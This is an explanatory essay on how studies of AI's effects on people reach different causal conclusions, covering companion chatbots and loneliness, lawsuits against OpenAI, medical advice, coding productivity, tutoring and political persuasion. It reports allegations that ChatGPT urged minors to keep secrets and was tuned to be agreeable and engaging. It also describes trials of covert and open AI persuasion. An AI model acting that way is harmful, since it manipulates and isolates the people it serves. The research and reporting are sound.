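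Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can intervene anywhere in a neural network, as precisely as they like, and repeat the experiment perfectly. Few scientists have such good access to what they study. The paper also distinguishes two standards for an explanation. It has *behavioural faithfulness* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps match the model's as well.

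Suppose a tiny network takes two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Or it could check separately whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, and output 1 if either is true.

| A | B | Output | At least one | Both | Only A | Only B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
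| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two procedures give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by trying inputs. Intervening inside the network might distinguish them. If the network uses the "at least one but not both" procedure, forcing its "both" value to 0 when A and B are 1 should switch the output from 0 to 1.

Looking inside the network does not always settle the matter. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used simple logical tasks like this one and networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the tests for matching the network's internal causes and effects, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same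 network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single true internal explanation. This claim is compatible with the experiments, since one true explanation may exist even if the usual tests cannot identify it. A large language model has far too many candidate explanations to list, so a researcher who finds one that fits cannot tell how many others also fit. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which should at least rule out some candidates.

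How much it matters which circuit was responsible depends on the claim. The added sentence changed the chatbot's reply whichever circuit produced the change. But if a company disables one circuit to stop its chatbot from advising teenagers to stay home, another circuit may still produce the same advice. Even a complete account of the model would not show whether any teenager followed the advice.

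### Randomizing people

To find out what the chatbot does to people, psychologists compare groups. Let Y(1) be a person's loneliness after a month with a companion chatbot, and Y(0) the same person's loneliness after the same month without one. The effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but only one of the two months ever happens. A randomized controlled trial estimates the average effect instead:

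E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

where E means the average over the population. Because chance decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, including things that nobody thought to measure. The control group's loneliness then shows roughly what the chatbot group's would have been.

Psychologists can learn this without knowing anything about the mechanism, although, as with harm, the average does not reveal who was affected.

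*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts the rules for such trials to AI. Its 33 guidelines fall under five principles, including construct validity, external validity and *internal validity*. Internal validity is the degree to which a difference between the groups comes from the treatment. Some threats to it, such as participants dropping out, are familiar from medicine. Others are particularly serious for AI, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot and its maker can change it overnight.

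One such threat is that people in the control group use AI anyway. Suppose a companion chatbot makes every user 5 points lonelier. If 80% of the chatbot group use it, but so do 30% of the control group, the expected difference between the groups is only

5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 2.5 points.

If the researchers have recorded who used the chatbot, they can divide the difference in loneliness between the groups by the difference in use, 0.5, to recover the 5 points. This assumes that the assignment affects loneliness only by changing who uses the chatbot, and that nobody does the opposite of what the researchers ask. When the effect varies from person to person, the corrected figure applies only to people whose use depended on the assignment. It excludes devoted users who would have used a chatbot in either group, who may be the ones parents worry about most.

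People in a trial can also affect one another. Suppose teenagers with the chatbot become 4 points lonelier and see less of their friends in the control group, who become 2 points lonelier as a result. The trial would show a difference of 2 points, although the chatbot had made both groups lonelier. The guidelines recommend choosing a unit of randomization that fits how people influence one another. In a loneliness trial, researchers could assign whole schools to each condition instead of individual pupils, but they would then need many more participants because pupils at one school tend to resemble one another.

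A model may also change during a trial. If half of the participants use a version that makes them 6 points lonelier, and the other half use an update that makes them 2 points less lonely, the average effect is a 2-point rise in loneliness, which is not the effect of either version. The guidelines therefore recommend *pinning* the version, which means using the same one throughout. The drawback is that the trial then differs from ordinary use, where people get updates.

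The guidelines also set a stricter statistical threshold than is customary. For a new causal claim, it is 0.005, so if there were no effect, a result this extreme would occur at most once in 200 trials. Psychologists have usually accepted one in 20. The stricter threshold makes false positives due to chance less likely, but it doesn't correct for a contaminated control group or a changing model.

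Researchers sometimes call such trials "uplift studies", a term the guidelines criticize as loosely used. The research organization RAND uses "uplift" for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute reserved it for help that AI might give to people trying to cause harm, while OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. The shared term could lead readers into the jingle fallacy, treating different things as the same because they have the same name. A 10% uplift could describe an office worker, a would-be attacker or a new version of a model.

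### Effects on a population and on one person

Policymakers usually need to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Suppose a government considers banning companion chatbots for people under 18. Some teenagers would lie about their age to keep using them, others would confide in a general-purpose chatbot instead, and others might spend the time watching videos. So even a perfectly run trial that compares using a companion with not using one would estimate the average effect of using one, which is different from the effect of the ban.

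Courts often have to decide what caused one person's injury. In American cases about drugs and chemicals, they distinguish *general causation*, whether a product can cause a certain kind of injury, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. Experimental trials and large surveys mainly help with general causation. For specific causation, courts usually start with the *but-for test*, which asks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that it probably would not have happened.

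The but-for test sometimes gives the wrong answer. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either alone would have destroyed, neither fire passes the test, because the house would have burned without it. Courts therefore often ask whether each fire was a substantial factor. The test also counts too many things as causes. For example, the inventor of the telephone is a but-for cause of every crime arranged by phone. The law therefore also requires *proximate cause*, which limits liability to consequences that are closely enough connected to the conduct, often because the defendant could have foreseen them. Deciding what is close enough is partly a judgement about responsibility, which an experiment can't replace.

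Both requirements matter in the lawsuits that families have brought against OpenAI. One, from October 2026, concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. According to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026), the teenager had no history of mental health problems, and a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This is an argument by elimination. If nothing else explains the death, the chatbot becomes a more likely cause. How much more likely depends on how thoroughly anyone looked for other causes and whether an investigation could be expected to find them.

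In an earlier case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after his suicide and presented his chat logs. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes OpenAI's reply, which denied responsibility and said any harm was caused at least partly, "directly and proximately", by Raine's misuse and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The two sides could agree on what would have happened without the chatbot and still disagree about whether this defence holds.

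### Lonely users in 16 countries

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published the largest recent survey on companion chatbots and loneliness. They questioned 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August. In the median country, 33% had used AI as a companion or friend.

Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?* reports that users of AI companions had about 70% higher odds of high loneliness than non-users, after adjustment for other factors. This doesn't mean that 70% more of them were very lonely, because odds are the number of people who are very lonely divided by the number who are not. For example, if 30% of non-users are very lonely, their odds are 30 to 70. Multiplying these odds by 1.7 gives 51 to 70, which means that about 42% of users are very lonely.

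The researchers quoted in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) say they cannot tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the pattern. They do not conclude that AI companions cause loneliness.

Some evidence suggests that loneliness leads people to AI. The Rithm Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 2,383 Americans aged 13 to 24 and identified a group who use AI instead of people because they feel unable to take their problems to those around them. KIRO 7's *Young people turn to AI to be ‘their real, unfiltered selves’* reports that a 24-year-old man went back to AI when he realized that people were tired of hearing him complain about the same thing. By his own account, the trouble with people came first. Loneliness could still be both a cause and an effect of his AI use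 if he then stopped trying to talk to anyone.

Another possibility is a *confounder*, a factor that affects both chatbot use and loneliness. In an invented group of 1,000 young people, a companion chatbot has no effect on anyone, and 300 people have nobody to confide in. Of these 300, 50% are very lonely and 60% use the chatbot. Of the other 700, 20% are very lonely and 20% use it.

| | Nobody to confide in | Somebody to confide in | Everyone |
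|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 180, of whom 90 are very lonely | 140, of whom 28 are very lonely | 320, of whom 118 (37%) are very lonely |
| Non-users | 120, of whom 60 are very lonely | 560, of whom 112 are very lonely | 680, of whom 172 (25%) are very lonely |

Within each column, users and non-users are equally likely to be lonely. In the whole group, users' odds of being very lonely are about 70% higher, which is similar to Gallup's result. An analyst who knew which people had a confidant could correct for this, but statistical adjustment works only for factors that the survey measured well.

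Adjusting for too much can also mislead. Gallup built an index of "digital attachment" from the time people spend on their favourite platform, how often they are online in bed at night, and how lost they feel without their phones. NDTV's *More Connected, More Lonely?* reports that 20% of people with low attachment had high loneliness, compared with 42% of those with very high attachment. If attached people are both lonelier and more inclined to try an AI companion, an analyst should adjust for attachment. But if the companion keeps them on their phones at night, the adjustment would remove part of the companion's effect on loneliness. Gallup asked about everything at once, so an analyst cannot tell from the answers which came first.

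The sample limits even the descriptive findings. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup used non-random online samples in 14 of the countries. Interviewers questioned nationally representative samples face to face only in Kenya and South Africa. Still, the survey shows that a service for lonely young people should expect many of them to be talking to chatbots, whatever the cause.

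### A trial in which everyone had a chatbot

In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week randomized trial with 981 adults. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants assigned to personal conversations became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

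The trial is evidence that the type of conversation affects loneliness. It could not show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it, because every group used ChatGPT.

In a randomized trial, people who used ChatGPT more each day were also lonelier, whatever type of conversation they had. This does not answer the original question, because the trial did not randomly assign how long people talked, and lonely participants may have talked more. The finding has the same weakness as Gallup's, which readers could easily miss if they skip from the word "randomized" to the conclusion.

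The participants were adults, whereas many of Gallup's respondents were under 18, and four weeks may be too short for friendships to weaken. A better trial for this question would include a group without a chatbot. Researchers could recruit people who have never used a companion chatbot and give one to half of them, or recruit regular users and ask half of them to stop. These two designs would measure different effects, because someone who has just lost a companion of two years may feel lonely for a month even if starting to use it did no harm. Researchers would also find it hard to justify giving lonely 15-year-olds a product they suspect will harm them.

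Tests of model behaviour avoid that difficulty because researchers can write messages in the style of a 15-year-old without involving one. Arizona's attorney general alleges that ChatGPT encourages minors to keep information from parents, relatives and friends. Evaluators could check this by sending it 1,000 messages from imaginary teenagers with secrets, changing one detail at a time to see what leads it to advise secrecy. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some protections in ChatGPT's version for teenagers do not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

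A bad result in such a test would justify fixing the chatbot, but it would not show that anyone had become lonelier, because teenagers might ignore the advice. A good result would not show that the chatbot is harmless either, because a chatbot that always told its users to see their friends could still isolate them if they spent every evening talking to it.

### What the states have to prove

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), their two main claims are that OpenAI misled users about ChatGPT's safety, in breach of consumer protection laws, and that it created a public nuisance by exposing residents to health and safety risks. The states want changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

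Most of the allegations concern self-harm, delusions, violence and dangerous medical advice. Arizona's allegations are the most closely related to loneliness. Besides the claim about secrets, the state accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT "extraordinarily agreeable" and draw people into spending more time on it, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*.

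Arizona could win its consumer fraud claim without proving that ChatGPT made anyone lonelier, because the state's Consumer Fraud Act forbids deception in selling or advertising whether or not anyone was misled or harmed. The claim could also fail even if ChatGPT did isolate teenagers, if OpenAI said nothing misleading and concealed nothing important. A reviewer should therefore not treat a verdict for either side as a finding about loneliness. The states will probably need evidence of actual harm to recover money for young people who were harmed.

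The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. The eight suits are separate, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states coordinated them, share the same lawyers, and used large passages of identical text. Iowa's petition also cites lawsuits that families had already filed, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). Treating the states' suits and the families' suits as independent reports would therefore count some deaths more than once.

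Like the trials, the lawsuits face the problem of changing versions. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers. The states reply that the new version may be no less dangerous. A court could find that the older product injured someone and still learn little about the one that teenagers use now.

Even if Gallup's whole association were causal, it would not show that a chatbot caused a particular user's loneliness. In the earlier example, 42 of every 100 companion users are very lonely, compared with 30 if they had not used a companion. If the chatbot never relieves anyone's loneliness, it is responsible for 12 of the 42 cases, or 29%. A very lonely user chosen at random would then fail the but-for test, because she would probably have been very lonely anyway.

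But the chatbot may help some people. If it relieved 10 users and isolated 22 others, the total would still be 42, and it would be responsible for 22 of them, or 52%. The survey results would be the same in both cases, but a court that relied on the percentages alone would reach opposite verdicts. Lawyers therefore look for evidence about the individual, such as years of messages, a change in behaviour soon after the first conversation, or friends who remember when the person stopped answering invitations. Such evidence can make a strong case about one teenager, but it does not show how common her experience is, because people who benefited from a chatbot have no reason to sue.

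### Different questions and real disagreements

An *estimand* is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, defined by its population, treatment, comparison and outcome. Lawsuits also involve comparing what happened with an alternative, though they do not have estimands in the strict sense.

| Evidence | What differs | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup's survey | Whether people have chosen to use AI as a companion | Young people who have not | Reported loneliness |
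| OpenAI and MIT trial | The type of conversation or voice | Adults who used ChatGPT in another way | Loneliness after four weeks |
| Tests of model behaviour | One feature of the messages or the model | The same model without that feature | The chatbot's reply |
| States' consumer protection claims | OpenAI's statements and omissions | Honest statements about safety | Deception of consumers |

Four results could all be true whether or not AI companions make young people lonelier: lonely young people are more likely to use companions, voice makes no difference, ChatGPT encourages every imaginary teenager to go out, and Arizona wins its case. Much of the apparent conflict between disciplines involves compatible results like these, and people can resolve it by writing down what they are comparing.

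One remaining disagreement would be whether anybody can establish a cause without an experiment. According to the guidelines for trials, seeing AI use and an outcome together does not show that one caused the other. Yet hardly anyone doubts that smoking causes lung cancer, even though no scientist ever randomly assigned people to smoke for 30 years. Epidemiologists relied on many kinds of observation that would have been hard to explain any other way. Nobody has evidence of that quality about companion chatbots, which have been popular for only a few years and keep changing.

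Researchers also disagree about whether they need to know the mechanism behind an effect. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations based on what happens inside a model, and compare a model that people trust only for its track record to an oracle. Someone who runs trials can reply that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Evidential pluralists, who hold that a causal claim normally requires evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism, would partly agree with each side. Knowing the mechanism matters for applying a finding to other systems. If a trial shows that one chatbot increases loneliness and nobody knows why, researchers have little basis for predicting what its successor will do.

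The most basic disagreement is about what a cause is. It arises in cases of preemption, where one cause produces an effect that another would have produced anyway. Suppose a chatbot persuades a teenager to skip a party that, unknown to her, the host has already cancelled. A psychologist would say that the advice made no difference, because she would have missed the party anyway, while someone reading the chat log could say that the advice caused her to miss it. They agree on all the facts and on what would have happened without the advice, so no further study could settle the disagreement.

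## Why do studies of the same use of AI disagree?

Studies of the same use of AI usually disagree because the researchers defined the outcome differently, made different comparisons (a different way of using the AI, or a different alternative to it), or worked in different settings. They seldom disagree because the researchers have different ideas of what a cause is. If differences in outcome, comparison and setting don't explain the conflict, the findings contradict each other and at least one of them is wrong. Research on medical advice, software work, tutoring and political persuasion all includes studies that seem to conflict, but only the research on software contains a clear contradiction.

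### Medical advice

For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what level of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult either a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any other source they liked. They also gave the same ten scenarios to the models directly.

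| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better on either question than people who didn't. Someone who read only the first column could truthfully report either that these models are 95% accurate or that they don't help the public. Both rows cover the same scenarios and models, but the first measures capability as an average score and the second as assisted ability, or how well people do with a model's help.

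Participants left out symptoms, and they didn't always adopt a correct suggestion. In an invented example, patients mention the decisive symptom 60% of the time, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and patients accept the right answer 60% of the time. The success rate is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6, or 34%. A perfect model would raise it to only 36%, while getting every patient to mention the symptom would raise it to 57%.

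The size of the conflict also depends on the question. The gap between models and their users was at least 60 percentage points for naming a condition. It was at least 12 points for choosing the level of care, mainly because the models themselves did badly. Choosing the level of care may matter more in practice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. 41% of people who use AI this way said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

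Models can give bad advice about how urgently to seek care even when no patient misstates the facts. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 study in which Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on written cases. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that people could have handled at home. Bean and Payne's trial therefore shouldn't be taken to show that users are the only obstacle to good triage, though that is roughly true of diagnosis.

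A smaller trial seems to contradict the finding that models don't help people. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students tried to diagnose written cases, and half of the students used a language model. Those students put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right, and none of the others did.

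One trial gave medical students cases of rare rheumatic disease, and the other gave members of the public common complaints. Medical students know which findings to type in and can recognise a plausible answer. Rare rheumatic diseases also leave more room for a tool to help than common complaints do. Either difference could explain the results, and nobody can tell how much each contributes without giving the same cases to students and to the public. The results don't contradict each other, because a tool can help trained people without helping untrained ones.

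The models in Bean and Payne's trial are now old. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written emergencies, some with misleading clues. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) asked three models patients' questions about breathing problems and checked whether the answers stayed the same when the questions were repeated. Both studies tested the models without patients using them. A newer model might ask for symptoms a patient forgets to mention, which would recover some of the lost information. Finding out how much would take another trial with patients.

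### Software work

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a model solves one if its code passes the project's tests. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 62% of them. Over the following months METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial of how such models affected the work of professional programmers.

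*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is a METR study of 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet built in. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

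The benchmark and the trial conflict largely because they define success differently. Code can pass its tests and still lack documentation, break the project's style rules or be hard to maintain. METR checked this in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by giving an AI agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but the projects could not have accepted any of it without further work.

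The comparison differs too. A benchmark score doesn't involve a human alternative, whereas the trial compared developers who had AI with the same developers working without it. Whether AI saves time depends on how fast the person already is. If a developer always tries the AI first and does the task by hand when that fails, then

average time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

where c is the time spent on instructing the AI and checking its work, p is the chance that the result is usable, and T is the time the task takes by hand. AI saves time only if p is greater than c/T.

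With invented values of 20 minutes for c and 40% for p, an expert who could fix a bug in 30 minutes by hand needs an average of 38 minutes with AI, which is 27% longer. With the same tool and success rate, a newcomer who would need two hours by hand averages 92 minutes, which is 23% less. METR deliberately chose experts working on code they knew well, while much of the earlier research that found a speed-up used artificial tasks, so the results are compatible.

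The developers' own estimates are harder to reconcile with the trial. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they thought they had needed 80 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 119. Both figures are for the same people, tasks and quantity, so differences in definition, comparison or setting can't explain the gap. One of the figures is wrong, and the recorded time is more credible than a memory of it. The developers may have found the work less tiring, which could be a good reason to use AI, but they were asked to estimate time.

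Surveys of how much time people think AI saves them are weak evidence. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work, but data from their software tools showed a steep rise in the time colleagues spent reviewing proposed changes. By May 2026, records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams showed that individual gains had persisted but that reviewing time, bugs and failures had grown several times faster. The individual and team figures can both be right, because a colleague may spend two extra hours reviewing or fixing code that took an hour less to write. Nobody randomly assigned these teams to use AI, so AI might not have caused all the changes.

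METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026), reports effects in the opposite direction from the first trial. It estimates that returning developers from the original group needed about 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that newly recruited developers needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

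*Vibe Coding* describes the estimate for the original group as essentially unchanged. The reviewers seem to have read an 18% speed-up as another slowdown, an easy mistake when one trial reports a change in time and the next a change in speed. Anyone who relied on the review would think that better models had made no difference to these developers.

METR called the new data very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. For example, if a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds those four, the trial will find no saving. The true speed-up in early 2026 was therefore probably larger than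 METR's estimate, and the result from 2025 applies to tools that hardly anyone still uses.

### Tutoring

Three 2026 trials of AI tutors reported a clear gain, a small gain and a loss. In Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), teachers in Sierra Leone built half of their maths lessons around the company's chatbot. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial maths sessions in Tennessee, where pupils practised on Khan Academy and could ask its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help. Jing Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland added an AI study assistant to some instructors' course websites, a trial described in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) and Playtech's *AI la facultate*.

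| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils in remedial maths at 18 schools | About 2,400 students of 30 instructors |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Comparison | Ordinary lessons | Ordinary remedial sessions, often with other software | Teaching without the assistant |
| Outcome | Independent maths test | The district's standard maths test | Final grades |
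| Use of the AI | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | Median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

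The most obvious explanation is that people used the AI differently. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the learning objectives, put pupils in pairs with the chatbot and led a discussion afterwards. In Tennessee, pupils had to do the practice exercises but could choose whether to ask the AI tutor for help. Almost every pupil tried the tutor at least once, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often pupils wrote to it.

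The trials also compared the AI with different alternatives. Fourteen of the 18 Tennessee schools used other maths software in at least some of their control sessions. The pupils with Khanmigo gained about as much as earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without an AI tutor, so the tutor may have added little. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the control classes had ordinary lessons. Earlier research cited by Oreopoulos and Low found that educational software had larger effects where it replaced especially weak teaching.

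*StudentBench* (2026) illustrates how much a study's findings can depend on what the AI is compared with. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. The two tutored groups made equivalent gains. If the trial had compared only those two groups, a careless reader might have concluded that AI tutoring had no effect.

Some of the gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49, which includes the Tennessee result. The pupils also started from different levels. In Sierra Leone, the gain was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation higher that a pupil started. The Tennessee pupils started about two thirds of a standard deviation below the average for their grade. A pupil that far behind in Sierra Leone would have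 gained about 0.13, half the headline figure. This estimate is rough, because being behind means something different in each country.

Readers can also create a difference by choosing which result to quote. Each trial has one figure for everyone who was offered the programme and a higher one for those who took part fully:

| | Everyone assigned to it | Full participation |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 0.26 | 0.38 (12 hours) |
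| Tennessee | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.14 (a full year) |

The highest figure for Sierra Leone is more than six times the lowest for Tennessee, but 0.26 is less than twice 0.14. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" 0.14. That is the right figure for a pupil who will take part all year, but a school district deciding whether to adopt the programme needs the lower one, because some of its pupils will leave or miss sessions. Google has a similar interest in its own result, though it hired an outside firm to write and run the tests.

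The Maryland result is the most surprising and the hardest to interpret. The loss of 0.37 comes from comparing sections of the same courses, with 1,353 students, where grades were 4.12 points lower out of 100 in the sections with access to the assistant. In the full sample, the loss was 2.88 points and not statistically significant. Only about 15% of students with access ever opened the assistant. If it affected only the people who used it, they would have had to lose about 28 points on average (4.12 ÷ 0.146) to explain the difference between sections. Even the smaller estimate would require an average loss of about 20 points. The assistant is unlikely to have caused losses that large, because 40% of its users opened it only once.

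Something else must explain at least part of the drop. Maryland Today reports that the assistant may have reduced attendance at office hours and the time students spent with instructors and classmates, perhaps even for students who never used it. Instructors may also have taught or graded differently because they knew they had the assistant. Or stricter graders may have been assigned the assistant by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 instructors. The trial is good evidence that one shouldn't expect grades to rise just from switching on such a tool, but weak evidence that talking to an AI tutor makes students learn less.

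Grades differ from test scores because they can include homework, which students can do with AI, and because they reflect each instructor's standards. Oreopoulos and Low describe an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that only gave hints avoided this harm. Unrestricted access would therefore have raised grades in a course that graded the practice problems and lowered them in one that graded the exam. But the difference between grades and test scores can't explain the result in Maryland, since help with homework should have raised grades there.

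The university setting doesn't seem to explain the disagreement either. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), researchers encouraged instructors to design their own uses of AI for their courses. In a trial with 7,200 students, these designs improved results on supervised, in-person exams. This trial differs from Maryland's in who designed the use of AI and in the outcome, so we can't tell from it which difference matters more. Together with the results from Sierra Leone, though, it suggests that AI helps more when teachers plan how students will use it.

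Playtech reports that 73.8% of requests from students in Maryland were for answers, explanations or solutions, while Google found that pupils in Sierra Leone mainly sought direct answers in only 5% of conversations. These figures don't establish that the Maryland students misused the assistant, because the two studies measured different things. A request for an explanation counts towards the first figure but might count as an effort to understand in the second. Playtech also counted requests, whereas Google counted conversations. The figures may well reflect a real difference between the groups, but the 69-point gap doesn't measure its size.

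### Persuasion

In June 2026, researchers reported that AI is better than expert humans at changing people's minds. In November, another team reported that a chatbot had barely changed anyone's mind in eight weeks of attempts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The researchers paid the debaters to prepare and rewarded them for success. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI moved opinions by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3 and ordinary people by 4.7.

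In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against each participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

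| | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The second row shows that almost all of the disagreement comes from comparing different treatments, one covert and occasional, the other open and concentrated. When Velez and colleagues used open persuasion, as Hackenburg and colleagues had, they also found a large effect. The conflicting findings also don't come from opposing groups of researchers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had already found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models outperform standard campaign advertisements, and Kalla is also an author of the paper by Velez and colleagues.

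The covert chatbot may have had little effect because few participants heard its arguments. It could argue only when economic policy came up, and many people seldom discuss that with a chatbot. If one participant in ten had a conversation as persuasive as the open one and the others had none, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what the trial found. The average could be the same if everyone heard the arguments but hardly anyone changed their mind. The first explanation would be less reassuring, because a chatbot that steered conversations towards politics could then have a much larger effect.

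Results from Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that covert persuasion is inherently weaker. Their AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited it to short messages at human speed, it made about 12 and no longer had an advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. A chatbot that slips an argument into an answer about something else can hardly make 37 claims without revealing that it is trying to persuade. But this is an inference from a different experiment, and nobody has yet varied the number of claims in covert persuasion.

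Chance could also have affected the covert result. If the three groups were equal in size, the standard error of the difference between two of them would be about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The estimate of 0.034 would then be compatible with no effect or with one of about 0.12. Even 0.12 is a third of the effect of one open conversation, so the covert effect would still be much smaller.

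The "points" in these studies measure different things, so they are easy to confuse. Hackenburg and colleagues' 13 points are an average shift on a scale from 0 to 100, while Velez and colleagues' 21 points are a change in answers to a yes-or-no question. Hackenburg and colleagues also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised these donations by 21 points, which here means 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Even within the November trial, open persuasion was about 11 times as effective as covert persuasion when measured in standard deviations but about 20 times as effective in percentage points, partly because of rounding.

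Attitudes and actions are also different outcomes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a conversation that changes more minds doesn't necessarily lead more people to act.

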